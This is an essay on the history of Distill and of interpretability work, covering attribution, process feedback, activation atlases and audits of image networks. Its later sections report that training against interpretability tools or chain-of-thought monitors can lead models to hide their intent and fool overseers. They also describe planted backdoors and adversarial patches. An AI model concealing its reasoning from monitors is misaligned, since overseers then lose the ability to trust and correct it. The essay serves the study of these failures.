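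Distill's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, mentions safety once, in a call to make machine learning transparent "so we can understand and safely control how they work". The page now also announces the journal's closure, so this wording may not date from the journal's 2017 launch. Even if it does, it is one line among several about notation, PDFs and academic credit.

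Open Philanthropy, which funded Distill's prize, was more explicit about safety. Its *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* records a $25,000 grant in March 2017 under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Open Philanthropy hoped the prize would encourage a culture of fully understanding machine learning systems, which could make undesirable side effects less likely. It also wanted to meet researchers who wrote clearly about these systems, expecting that they might be more willing to think clearly about the risks. Better interpretability was a possible further benefit but "not a major consideration".

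Two years later, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger described a much larger role for Distill. By his account, Olah wanted to change what kind of work the machine learning field rewards. Researchers got hired, promoted and tenured mainly for conference papers, which reviewers judged by whether they set a new record on a benchmark. A researcher who spent a year finding out how an existing model worked would have little to show a hiring committee. Distill was meant to be an "adapter" that turned such work into publications a university would recognize. The eventual goal was a field that designs models deliberately, based on an understanding of why they work.

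Hubinger also reported why Olah expected researchers to move into interpretability. Studying a trained network takes much less computing power than training a record-breaking one, so people outside the richest laboratories could still do important work. The field was also new enough that early results came fairly easily. Olah hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists too, because they already knew how to trace the parts of a complicated system that nobody had designed.

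The 2017 and 2019 aims for Distill overlap but differ. Goh's article on momentum succeeds by the 2017 standard because it explains a known method very well, but it does little for the 2019 plan, which needs people to investigate what particular models have learned. *Feature Visualization* serves both aims. Olah may have had the larger plan from the beginning, or he may have come to see the journal this way as his work on interpretability grew. The 2021 statement, which he drafted with three colleagues, also describes Distill as an adapter, but between traditional and online publishing, to support explanations, interactive articles and visualizations. The founders' public reasons therefore do not support treating Distill as a safety project from the outset.

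### Why the editors stopped

On July 2, 2021, the editors put Distill on hiatus for a year, with the option of extending it indefinitely, and the journal has since stopped taking submissions. They no longer believed that publishing unconventional articles in a journal helped them gain recognition from institutions. In their experience, open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and publication in a journal didn't sway conservative ones. They also decided that the main obstacle had always been the amount of work these articles took and the shortage of people who could do both the science and the design, rather than the lack of a venue.

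The week Distill launched, Mullenbach (2017) worried that better tools would not give researchers time to think of good analogies, and that companies could afford to hire people for this work when universities could not. Distill estimated in its guidance that each article took 100 hours or more. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Greydanus (2020) wrote that he had deleted everything and started again a couple of times while writing a Distill article, though he believed the process made him a better researcher. He later helped draft the hiatus statement.

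The work also fell on editors, who estimated in 2018 that mentoring authors could take 20 to 80 hours per article, on top of their regular jobs. In the terms of "Research Debt", $a$ was very large, volunteers were supplying much of it, and several of them burned out. The role was also awkward, because an editor who had spent weeks helping an author might then have to reject the article. Editors whose help amounted to co-authorship risked being accused of self-promotion if they accepted the credit.

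The 2019 argument depended on the step the editors gave up on. If publication in Distill did not change how most institutions judged a researcher, it could not do much to redirect careers towards understanding models. The editors offered no data on hiring or promotion, only their impression after running the journal, but they had good reason to hope for the opposite conclusion. They still thought Distill had produced a lot of value, though not by being a journal.

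### Explaining after Distill

The editors recommended that authors publish for themselves, using Distill's free template. David Ha and his collaborators had already published an article on world models this way, on its own website. Another option was VISxAI, a workshop on using visualization to explain AI. The best-known successor for interpretability is the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interactive articles about the insides of language models. Pollock (2025), in an admiring note on Distill, listed the thread alongside the hiatus statement. The thread keeps much of Distill's format but lacks its neutrality, since it belongs to one company. Olah had argued in 2017 that company blogs shut out collaborators.

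Alignment researchers took up the idea as well as the format. Among them, a "distillation" is often a clear rewriting of someone else's difficult argument (elsewhere in machine learning, the word means training a small network to imitate a large one). *Calling for Student Submissions*, the announcement of an AI safety distillation contest, offered a first prize of $2,500 and up to 16 smaller ones. The listed texts included a technical report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Judges were to score depth of understanding and originality of insight as well as clarity, consistent with Olah and Carter's view that explaining is more than polish. Such a contest pays for the work directly, without requiring a university to recognize it.

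Distill most clearly benefited machine learning in general. Its first articles covered attention, handwriting generation and t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) uses the t-SNE article as an example of research made understandable. Explanations like these help anyone who builds models, including people who only want to build stronger ones faster, so clarity alone doesn't help safety work more than it helps other machine learning work.

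Any advantage for safety came from the subjects that authors chose. Distill published the main visualization articles and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, in which Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that training AI to do what people want requires studying people. Distill gave this work an audience, but nobody appears to have measured how many of those readers went on to work on safety, or whether they would have done so anyway. Open Philanthropy estimated a 60% chance that the prize would have run just as well without its money.

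## The 2018 building-blocks article: from user trust to human oversight

Feature visualization shows what a neuron responds to, but not whether the neuron affected the network's output. InceptionV1 may have a good floppy-ear detector that fires on a photograph of a Labrador, but the label could still have come from the grass behind the dog. In Google's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan admitted that their work from the previous year had not connected neurons to what the network does in practice. The article makes this connection by combining feature visualization with methods that researchers had mostly studied separately. It also suggests that people could use the results to train networks, and most of its case for safety depends on that suggestion.

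### A dictionary of pictures

The article's main example is a photograph of a puppy next to a kitten. InceptionV1 has classes for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat", so a person can ask which parts of the picture counted towards each label.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pairs each number in an activation vector with the feature visualization of its neuron and sorts the pairs from strongest to weakest activation. Olah and his co-author Ian Johnson named the result a semantic dictionary. For a position on the puppy's head, a person sees pictures of floppy ears, dog snouts and fur instead of a column of numbers.

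The article advises against naming each neuron, although this would be simpler, because names lose information. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how far the ear droops, how long it is and what surrounds it, but they would all get the same name. Other detectors might respond to something familiar that has no short description, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, or to patterns people have no concept for. A picture can represent any of these, but a person still has to interpret it and may get it wrong, as with unit 143, whose "dog head" turned out to be fur.

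The same technique can summarize a whole photograph. The program makes one picture for the entire activation vector at each position, arranges these pictures in a grid over the photograph, and scales each one by the strength of the activations there. The grids of successive layers show how the network builds up from edges to the animals' ears and legs.

### Activation times gradient

A semantic dictionary shows that a detector fired, but not how this affected the label. For that, the article uses attribution. Its method needs two numbers for each neuron: how strongly it fired, and how fast the class's logit would rise if it fired a little more. The second number is the gradient, which backpropagation supplies. Their product is the neuron's attribution:

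$$A_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial l_k}{\partial h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $l_k$ is the logit of class $k$.

Suppose a layer has only three channels and three positions. For "Labrador retriever", let the gradient be 0.5 for the floppy-ear channel, 0.3 for the dog-snout channel and −0.4 for the whisker channel. (In a real network the gradient would also vary with position.)

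| Position | Floppy ear | Dog snout | Whiskers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy's face, left | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Puppy's face, right | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Kitten's face | 0 | 0 | 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Total | 3.0 | 0.9 | −1.2 | 2.7 |

The right-hand column shows spatial attribution, or where the evidence for the label came from. The bottom row shows channel attribution, or what kind of evidence it was. A detector can activate strongly and still have an attribution score close to zero if the later layers make little use of it.

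The method is approximate because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and multiplying it by the whole activation assumes that the same rate holds down to zero. For a neuron that fires at 4 with a gradient of 0.5, the method estimates that switching it off lowers the logit by 2, but if the rate changes along the way, the true drop could be 1 or 5. The researchers chose the method because it is simple. No attribution method seemed clearly right to them, and they expected that better ones could replace theirs without any change to the interfaces.

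The layers that put checkerboard patterns into feature visualizations also made spatial attribution maps noisy. Olah and his colleagues cancelled the patterns. Where a layer assigned all the attribution to the largest value in a block, they spread it over the block in proportion to the activations. These changes made the maps easier to read, but the maps no longer showed the network's exact gradients.

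Researchers usually displayed attribution as a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that contributed most to the label. The article criticizes saliency maps because a single pixel means little by itself and changes with the photograph's brightness or contrast, and because each map covers only one class at a time. With attribution to hidden layers, a person can ask about "floppy ear" instead of the redness of one pixel. The article's interface has attributions from each position to all 1,000 classes, and hovering over a position shows the classes it supports most.

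The formula also works between two hidden layers if a later neuron's activation replaces the logit. A person can click on the floppy-ear channel to see which earlier channels contributed to it and which later ones it supports.

### From a hundred thousand numbers to a few groups

Adding up a channel's effects across positions can hide its influence. Suppose a fur channel adds 2 to the Labrador logit at the puppy's position and subtracts 2 at the kitten's. Its total is zero, so it drops out of the ranking even though it mattered in both places. Looking at individual neurons would reveal this, but one layer has tens of thousands of them. Even the many channels with slight effects would take a person hours to audit, by the article's estimate.

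The remedy was to let an algorithm choose the units. Many channels tend to fire together in the same places, and a person can treat such a bundle as a single thing. Non-negative matrix factorization finds these bundles. The program writes the layer's activations as a matrix $V$ with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then looks for two smaller matrices, neither containing a negative number, whose product is as close as possible to $V$. For the three-channel layer above, two groups give an exact fit:

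$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\2&1&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the last matrix give the mix of channels in each group, and the columns of the matrix before it show where each group fires. The first group combines floppy ears with snouts and covers the puppy's face. The second consists of the kitten's whiskers. A group's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its parts, so the first group contributes 3.9 to the Labrador logit and the second contributes −1.2.

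The reduction is much larger in a real layer. A layer with 196 positions and 512 channels has 100,352 activations. Six groups reduce these to 4,248 numbers, and a person only has to look at six pictures and six heatmaps. Disallowing negative numbers suits a network whose activations are never negative, and in the researchers' experience it also gave more independent and meaningful groups.

The groups show different things depending on what the algorithm has to reproduce. Groups fitted to the activations show what the network detected, those fitted to the attributions show what caused the present decision, and those fitted to the gradients show what changes would alter it. The groups in one layer do not necessarily combine neatly into those of the next. The article describes a way to make them compatible by splitting each activation in proportion to its attribution to the later groups. The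 researchers were not confident in this formula and expected something better to replace it.

The groups also apply to only one photograph, and a new image needs a new factorization.

### A grammar of interfaces

The article treats these techniques as parts of a grammar. An interface shows some content, such as activations or attributions, in some style, such as feature visualizations or ordinary charts. The content belongs to a layer that the designer has divided into neurons, positions, channels or groups. Operations such as filtering select or transform that content.

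The figure at the top of the article is one combination of building blocks, designed to show why one label scored higher than another. It represents each channel of layer mixed4d with a picture and filters the channels by their attribution to the two labels. When the reader hovers over a channel, a heatmap shows where it fired.

Designers can use the grammar to look for combinations that nobody has built. Koh and Liang had shown how to estimate which training photographs influenced a network's output. If the grammar included training photographs, for example, a person could ask which photographs did most to make the floppy-ear detectors fire, and which did most to make those detectors count towards "Labrador retriever".

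### Two doubts about the building blocks

Olah and his colleagues called their interfaces speculative and devoted a section of the article to whether people should trust them. They first asked whether a neuron means roughly the same thing in every photograph, and whether its visualization captures that meaning. They had checked this for InceptionV1 the year before, using optimized pictures and real photographs. Many neurons had a consistent meaning that their visualizations captured, though some responded to several unrelated things. Adversarial images can also fool a single neuron, just as they fool a whole network.

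They answered that a detector can be useful without being flawless, and that its misfires can be interesting in themselves. That seems right for someone investigating a single puzzling label. It is less reassuring for someone who has to rule out hidden faults, because the dictionary doesn't show which of its entries will be misleading.

The second doubt was about attribution. Recent tests had found many attribution methods unreliable, and the idea itself may fail when pieces of evidence interact. Suppose a later neuron computes $y = ab$, where $a$ is the ear detector, $b$ is the snout detector, and both equal 1. If both start at 0 and $a$ rises first, $y$ stays at 0 until $b$ rises, so the snout detector gets all the credit, whereas the ear detector gets it all if $b$ rises first. The article calls such attribution "path-dependent" because the credit depends on the order of these changes.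 Activation times gradient avoids choosing a path, but it gives each detector a credit of 1, for a total of 2, although the output is only 1.

The researchers replied that the relationship between adjacent layers is essentially linear, so the order makes no difference. For layers further apart, they had found attribution between high-level features and the output much more consistent than attribution to the input, and they did not believe path-dependence dominated. An interface could also display how path-dependent an attribution is.

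The first reply is sound, but it does not cover the article's leading example, which uses mixed4d, because three more blocks separate that layer from the final layers of InceptionV1. The second reply relies on the researchers' experience, and the article gives no figures to support it.

The article also sets the standard that a trustworthy interface should not lead people to false conclusions about the model. This is stricter than accuracy, because every number in the table above could be correct and a person might still conclude that the ear alone decided the label. The researchers accepted that their interfaces fell short of this standard and showed only some aspects of a network's behaviour.

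### What the article was for

The article opens with three reasons for explaining a network's decisions: building confidence about how it will behave in the real world, detecting bias, and scientific curiosity. Its last sentence is more ambitious, describing interpretability as a potentially powerful tool for "meaningful human oversight" and for building "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems".

The acknowledgments suggest where this ambition came from. Besides Amodei and Christiano, they list Tom Brown, Catherine Olsson, Daniel Dewey and Ajeya Cotra for conversations on interpretability and safety. Dewey and Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, which had funded Distill's prize as part of its work on AI risk. Brown, Christiano and Amodei had helped write a 2017 paper on training systems from human preferences. The article's main safety argument builds directly on that method.

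The interfaces had a different origin. Mordvintsev built the first demonstrations in 2015, combining feature visualizations, activations and dimensionality reduction. Olah generalized them in early 2017 and added attribution.

Google's announcement of the article left out its safety argument. It presented the work as progress on one of the most exciting questions in deep learning, how networks do what they do, and compared it to an MRI scan. Six days later, *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks* (Olah, 2018) repeated the comparison for the general public and also left out safety, bias and oversight. Olah and Satyanarayan wrote both the first announcement and the text of the article, which were published on the same day, so the omission probably reflects the audience rather than their beliefs. Olah's silence on safety in the Distill launch posts of 2017 may likewise be weak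 evidence of what he believed.

Journalists focused on reliability. The New York Times article *Google Researchers Are Learning How Machines Learn* (2018) mentioned hiring decisions and self-driving cars, and reported Olah's view that seeing even part of how a decision was made could reveal ways it might fail. MIT Technology Review's *A new tool helps us understand what an AI is actually thinking* (2018) also used driving as its example of why opaque networks are a problem.

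Nearly everything the researchers built helps a user understand a single decision. A user who doubts a photograph's label can hover over part of the image, such as a puppy's ear, to see where the label came from. An overseer cannot examine millions of inputs this way, and neuron groups that apply to only one photograph do not build up knowledge of the network. The dictionary of neurons would help an overseer most because it carries over from one image to the next, provided the neurons' meanings are stable. The article does not test whether people catch more errors with these interfaces than without them, so even the case for their value to users rests on demonstrations. For overseers, it offers mainly a proposal, in one paragraph near the end.

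### Feedback on reasons

The proposal starts from training on human feedback, which is used when an objective, such as "creating interesting art", is hard to write down. The article points out that this fails if the fault does not show up where people are giving feedback, and describes two ways that can happen.

Some faults are spread too thinly for an evaluator to see in any single output. Suppose a system scores job applicants out of 100 and takes 2 points off every woman's score, while scores vary by about 10 points for legitimate reasons. No single score would look wrong, and an evaluator would need about 200 men and 200 women with comparable qualifications for the gap to reach twice its standard error. If she could see what contributed to each score, a detector for "woman" with a negative attribution might reveal the penalty in the first few cases.

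In the other, the system makes decisions in a bad way, but the consequences never occur during training. For example, two networks might learn to label Labradors from photographs in which the dogs always stand on grass. In network A, floppy ears contribute 4 to the logit and grass contributes 1. In network B, ears contribute 1 and grass contributes 4. Both logits are 5 and both labels are right, so feedback on labels cannot distinguish the networks, even though network B will fail on a Labrador in the snow.

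Process feedback means training a model on judgments of how it reached an answer, as well as on the answer. The article's aim is for models to make the right decisions "for the right reasons". A footnote explains why this is technically possible: essentially all of its interpretability techniques are differentiable, so backpropagation can run through them to the network's weights. In the Labrador example, training could add a penalty for relying on grass:

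$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{grass}} A_i^2$$

The sum covers the channels that detect grass, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.1 for network A and 1.6 for network B, so training would now favour A.

Someone still has to decide which reasons are right. Grass is poor evidence of a Labrador, but water is quite good evidence of a fireboat, so an evaluator who penalized every use of the background would make the network worse. Feedback on reasons is therefore harder to give than feedback on answers, and the article does not discuss whether people would be good at it.

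The article warns in a parenthesis of a more serious danger. Training of this kind optimizes the model to look the way people want in the interface, and without care "this may lead to the model fooling us". The penalty above already allows this. Consider a third network, C, in which 40 channels each carry 0.1 of evidence from grass. It relies on grass as much as B does, but the squares add up to only 0.4, so the penalty is 0.04, lower than for the well-behaved A. A different formula would fix this, but training could find another way to lower the penalty without reducing the reliance on grass, such as moving the evidence into channels whose pictures look like ears. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because gradient descent lowers the penalty by whatever route is easiest, and changing the picture may be easier than changing the decision. The article notes that related ideas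 had come up under the name "cognitive steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent one.

This makes the doubts about trust more pressing. Someone who uses attribution to study a finished network has to worry about its random errors. Once training rewards a good result in the interface, it pushes the network toward those errors. Olah and his colleagues acknowledge this in the section on trust, where they write that training with interpretability feedback puts the techniques "in the middle of an adversarial setting". They did not try the proposal, even on InceptionV1.

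### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now discuss process feedback mainly for language models, many of which write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read this passage without pictures. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone, which supports the 2018 argument for looking at reasons.

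The evidence also supports the 2018 warning. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalizing bad intentions in the written reasoning did not stop most misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from many laboratories left the question more open in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They thought that supervising the reasoning might make it a less faithful record but might also make models reason more safely, and they called for research on the trade-off. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) goes further and argues that developers should explicitly train models to write reasoning that is informative about their answers.

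Written reasoning can mislead even without such training. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI found its model GPT-6 Astra far better than its predecessor at controlling its visible reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British government test in which a model checking another model's actions missed more violations when it could also read the other model's reasoning.

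Other researchers train on what happens inside the network, which is closer to the 2018 proposal. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained a language model to correct its false claims, using rewards from probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not earn rewards by rearranging its activations. It could still have found wording that fooled the probes. In their experiments it learned the intended behaviour, though they thought more training might change this. In a small test on toxic language, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that whether a probe still worked after training against it depended on the training method. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use interpretability to find out what a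 model would learn from a set of human preferences before anyone trains on them.

Some people who work on AI safety call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) objects to the label. It concedes that using the technique on the most advanced models might do more harm than good, but argues that the technique could plausibly help a great deal and that only research can settle the matter. One reader replied that interpretability has to remain a held-out test, one that plays no part in training. If developers train a model until its internals look right, their appearance is no longer independent evidence that the model is safe.

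## Activation atlases: finding flaws by looking inside

An activation atlas is a map of the combinations of a network's neurons that commonly fire together across a million photographs. The interfaces of 2018 explained one photograph at a time, and pictures of single neurons do not show how neurons work together. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares neurons to letters and their combinations to words, which reveal far more about English than letters do. With these maps, the researchers found flaws in InceptionV1 that they had not known to look for, and they used those flaws to make the network mislabel photographs.

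### A map from a million photographs

To make an atlas of one layer, a program runs a million random photographs from ImageNet's training set through InceptionV1. From each photograph, it keeps the activation vector at one random position, avoiding the edges because the image border affects the values there.

The program then arranges these vectors on a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm that places similar vectors close together. UMAP preserves only some of the original structure, so neighbours on the map are usually similar, but the distance between far-apart clusters may mean little. Finally, the program lays a grid over the map, averages the vectors in each cell and uses feature visualization to make a picture of each average. It can also draw a cell larger if it contains more vectors.

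The usual way to visualize a combination of neurons $v$ is to maximize the dot product $h_{x,y}\cdot v$, where $h_{x,y}$ is the activation vector at position $(x,y)$ of the image that the program is making. The researchers got better pictures with an objective that gives more weight to the angle between the two vectors:

$$\frac{(h_{x,y}\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h_{x,y}\|\,\|v\|)^n} = (h_{x,y}\cdot v)\cos^n\theta$$

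Here $v$ is the cell's average vector, the double bars mean vector length, $\theta$ is the angle between $h_{x,y}$ and $v$, and $n$ sets how much the angle matters. With $n=0$ the formula is the dot product.

Suppose the average vector contains an ear detector and a snout detector in equal amounts, $v=(1,1)$. An image that excites only the ear detector, with $h=(4,0)$, has a dot product of 4. An image that excites both, with $h=(1.8,1.8)$, has a dot product of 3.6, so the plain method would score ears without a snout higher. With $n=1$ the scores become 2.8 and 3.6, and the image with both features wins. "Whitening" the activations first, which means rescaling them so that no direction is more stretched than the others, could also improve the pictures, though the researchers did not fully understand why.

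Each cell also has a label, which is the class its activations support most on average according to the 2018 attribution method. The labels are fairly arbitrary in early layers, where a texture is not much evidence for any particular class.

In the atlas for mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, animal heads fill the top left. Below them are fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, then beaches and open water. Lettering and people are on the other side. ImageNet has very few classes for people, but people appear in many of its photographs, and the atlas cells that show them support classes for things people use or wear, such as "hammer" and "bow tie". The people in the atlas have much the same skin colour, which the researchers suspected reflected the training photographs.

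Atlases of different layers show how the network combines features. In mixed4c, sand and water have separate cells, both of which support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, the last layer before the logits, a single cell combines the two.

### One class, then two

A whole atlas is overwhelming for someone who only wants to know how the network recognizes a fireboat, so the researchers faded out every cell that contributed little to "fireboat". The remaining cells at layer mixed4d showed windows, cranes and water. Windows were even stronger evidence for "streetcar", but fireboats had water in the background, while streetcars had buildings.

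A class atlas is a new map made only from the activations that support a given class. The researchers preferred t-SNE to UMAP to lay out this map. One way to choose the activations is to keep only those that support the class more than any other. This misses the fish around a snorkeler, which are better evidence for some kind of fish but still count towards "snorkel". The other way is to keep every activation that supports the class strongly enough, even if it supports another class more.

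To compare two classes, the program places each activation horizontally by the difference between its attributions to them, and puts similar activations at similar heights. Evidence for "snorkel" appears on the left and evidence for "scuba diver" on the right, with shared evidence in between. The researchers used the second filter here. The first filter would probably have hidden all the flaws they found, because each flaw involved good evidence for a third class.

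### A locomotive, a baseball and a plate of noodles

The comparison showed clear tubes and bird-like creatures on the "snorkel" side, and shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic on the "scuba diver" side. The metallic object also strongly supported the label "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognize divers' air tanks. The researchers tested this by pasting a picture that resembled the metallic object into a photograph of a snorkeler, which changed the label to "scuba diver".

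The next comparison was between "grey whale" and "great white shark". One detector associated with the shark label responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and pasting in a larger one changed it to "baseball".

The label would change with patch size in this way if the patch adds evidence for both shark and baseball. Suppose the logits for whale, shark and baseball start at 10, 8 and 2, and each unit of patch size adds 3 to the shark logit and 6 to the baseball logit. At size 1 the logits are 10, 11 and 8, so the label is shark. At size 3 they are 10, 17 and 20, so the label is baseball. The small patch changes the label to shark only because the whale and shark logits started close together.

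The third comparison was between "frying pan" and "wok". Most of the differences were sensible, since woks are rounder and deeper. But noodles also appeared on the wok side, and adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan could change its label to "wok".

These flaws have two different causes. The locomotive and the baseball involve what the article calls "multi-use" features, which are detectors that respond to different things that look alike and are closely related to polysemantic neurons. Photographs of sharks do not usually contain baseballs, so nothing in the data linked the two. The network had learned to use one detector for both, which is harmless unless a baseball appears next to a whale.

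The association between noodles and woks is a spurious correlation. The researchers guessed that ImageNet had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. If so, noodles were evidence for "wok" in the training photographs, and using them would have improved the network's accuracy in training. The remedy would be to add photographs of frying pans with noodles. It is less obvious what to add for the baseball example, because the problem is how the network represents teeth and stitching.

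### Ten patches and a thousand photographs

One altered photograph is weak evidence, since the researchers could have picked one that worked. They therefore tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label of about 2 in 5 photographs to the intended class. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when the researchers could choose the best patch size and the best of the four corners.

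A patch also hides part of the photograph. If it covers the whale's head, the whale logit may fall so far that "great white shark" becomes the top prediction whatever the patch depicts. This risk is greater with such similar classes, so the researchers compared each patch with a patch of random noise, which hides the same area. Noise is a sensible control for hidden evidence, but they would have needed a picture of an unrelated object, such as a teapot, to test whether any clear picture of an object would have had the same effect.

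Choosing which corner to put the patch in helped surprisingly little. If the four corners were independent attempts with a 40% chance each, at least one would succeed in $1-0.6^4$, or 87%, of the photographs. The actual figure was about 50%, which suggests that success depended mostly on the photograph and the patch, and much less on the patch's position.

OpenAI's announcement gives higher figures than the article's 2 in 5 because it describes particular attacks, while the article gives an overall success rate. Noodles in the corner of the image fooled the network 45% of the time, which is close to the overall rate. Some attacks on multi-use detectors succeeded as often as 93% of the time.

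The activation atlas work is better evidence than the demonstrations of 2018 because people looked at pictures of a network's activations, formed a hypothesis about its mistakes, and correctly predicted how it would label altered photographs. Carter told VentureBeat that the team had not known about the problem with noodles until they saw it in the atlas.

The evidence does not show that people can find a network's flaws reliably. The researchers chose which classes to compare, and they reported that some comparisons revealed no such patches and some suspicious icons had no effect. The 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, so checking them all in a single layer at one minute per pair would take more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

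The article also acknowledges that adversarial patches, small images that a program optimizes to fool a network, worked far more reliably than the team's pictures of real objects. The team had tested only one network and thought that a more systematic search would probably need a different method. Its own attacks interested the team because people had designed them from an understanding of the network.

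### What the map leaves out

An atlas can only show combinations of activations that occur in the photographs used to make it, so an audit can miss a flaw that those photographs rarely or never trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a network to label anything with a certain sticker on it as a bullfrog, and one training photograph in 3,000 has the sticker. A sample of a million photographs would include about 333 with the sticker. If the sticker covers 8% of each one, and the atlas takes one activation vector from a random position in each photograph, only about 27 of the million vectors would come from the sticker. They might form a small island on the map, or the program might average them with hundreds of ordinary vectors nearby. If the auditor has only clean photographs, the sticker would not appear at all.

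The averages can hide features even without an attacker. What appears depends on the algorithm and grid size, and a badly chosen grid can obscure important features. The researchers tried ordinary clustering methods instead, but found the pictures worse and harder to interpret. They also had no way to align the atlases of two layers, so similar features appear in unrelated places.

The same problem arises with two versions of a network. According to the article, a person comparing atlases of slightly different models would learn very little, so atlases were inadequate for helping researchers improve their models step by step. This is a serious gap for safety, because an overseer often needs to know what a new round of training has changed.

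### Two announcements on March 6, 2019

Google and OpenAI announced the atlases on the same day and gave different reasons for them. In the Google post, also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter introduces a "machine-learned alphabet for images" and shows the pointed ears and snowy woods of the "red fox" atlas, and the purple flowers that the network associates with artichokes. The post includes the baseball as a "shortcut" in a research model but makes no argument about audits or safety. Carter's stated hope is to make machine learning "more accessible and interpretable".

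Olah and Schubert's post for OpenAI begins with the use of AI in increasingly sensitive settings and presents the flaws as things an audit could find. It focuses especially on the noodles, which correlate with the right answer but aren't a reason for it, and compares this with how a model may become unfair or biased. Olah made the same comparison in speaking to VentureBeat and said that being able to audit deployed systems might be really important. The post ends by calling the collaboration "safety-relevant research".

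Both posts describe the same experiments by the same team, so the results cannot explain the difference. OpenAI's post also reports that the atlases worked better than expected, which made Olah and Schubert more optimistic that interpretability "in a strong sense" was possible for vision models.

The Distill article, most of which Carter wrote, falls between the two. It suggests that understanding how the network builds up its representation of a fireboat could increase confidence in models and reveal where they don't do what people want. It gives more space to creative uses, such as dipping a brush into a "tree" activation and painting with it. According to a copy of The Verge's report on the website gotcha!, Selvaraju, an outsider and the lead author of a well-known attribution method, said that work like this could make algorithms safer and less biased.

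### Automating the search

Three years later, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduced a more systematic method. The paper described the three attacks from the atlas article, and six from other work, as proofs of concept that relied on human trial and error. Its program reproduced all nine without human help.

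The program first optimizes a set of synthetic patches that make the network classify photographs of one class as another. These patches work well but are often hard to describe. The program then compares the activations they cause with those of 265,457 real images and keeps the 300 closest matches. It excludes any image that the network already associates with the target class, tests the rest on 50 photographs, and keeps the ten most effective.

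Casper and his colleagues ran this search on 5,000 pairs of classes, matching each ImageNet class with the five the network most often confused with it. In all but one pair, at least one real image fooled the network on at least one photograph. Only 6.9% of the selected images worked at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from photographs of the target class itself.

The results included both kinds of flaw described in the atlas article. Cats made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, which the researchers attributed to dataset bias. The network also treated black-and-white birds like killer whales, and red or orange cars like fiddler crabs, presumably because it represented each pair similarly.

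The search was much less successful for unrelated classes. Only one of 1,000 real images made the network mistake clothing for vehicles, street signs or traffic lights at least half the time. The baseball example was therefore typical in relying on two classes, whale and shark, that the network could already confuse.

### Hunting for planted flaws

These searches found flaws, but nobody knows how many they missed. Researchers can measure how many flaws a search misses by planting some in a network and checking whether someone else finds them. The "auditing game" in the 2019 case for interpretability as a safety strategy is based on the same idea. None of the benchmarks below tests an atlas directly, but some test similar methods.

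*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) compared 12 normal networks with 24 abnormal ones. One of its five methods was the caricature, an image optimized to produce activations like those of a particular photograph. A caricature is much like an atlas picture before averaging. A program checked whether an abnormal network's caricatures differed more from the normal networks' caricatures than those differed from one another.

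Caricatures exposed all six networks with a planted backdoor, a hidden rule that triggers wrong answers. They exposed only one of the four networks trained on photographs with the class number printed in the corner, the planted flaw most like the noodles. They failed for all three networks trained without images of a certain class, and for one trained on photographs with blurred faces. A person might have noticed differences that the program missed. But the program also had 12 normal networks for comparison, which the auditor of a new model would usually lack.

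Other benchmarks involve people directly. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans (their term for such backdoors) in an ImageNet network. The network labeled an image "bullfrog" if it contained a smiley emoji, "ice cream" if it had the texture of elephant skin, and "cicada" if there was a fork somewhere in the photograph. For each of nine methods, 100 people looked at the pictures it produced and tried to pick the right trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

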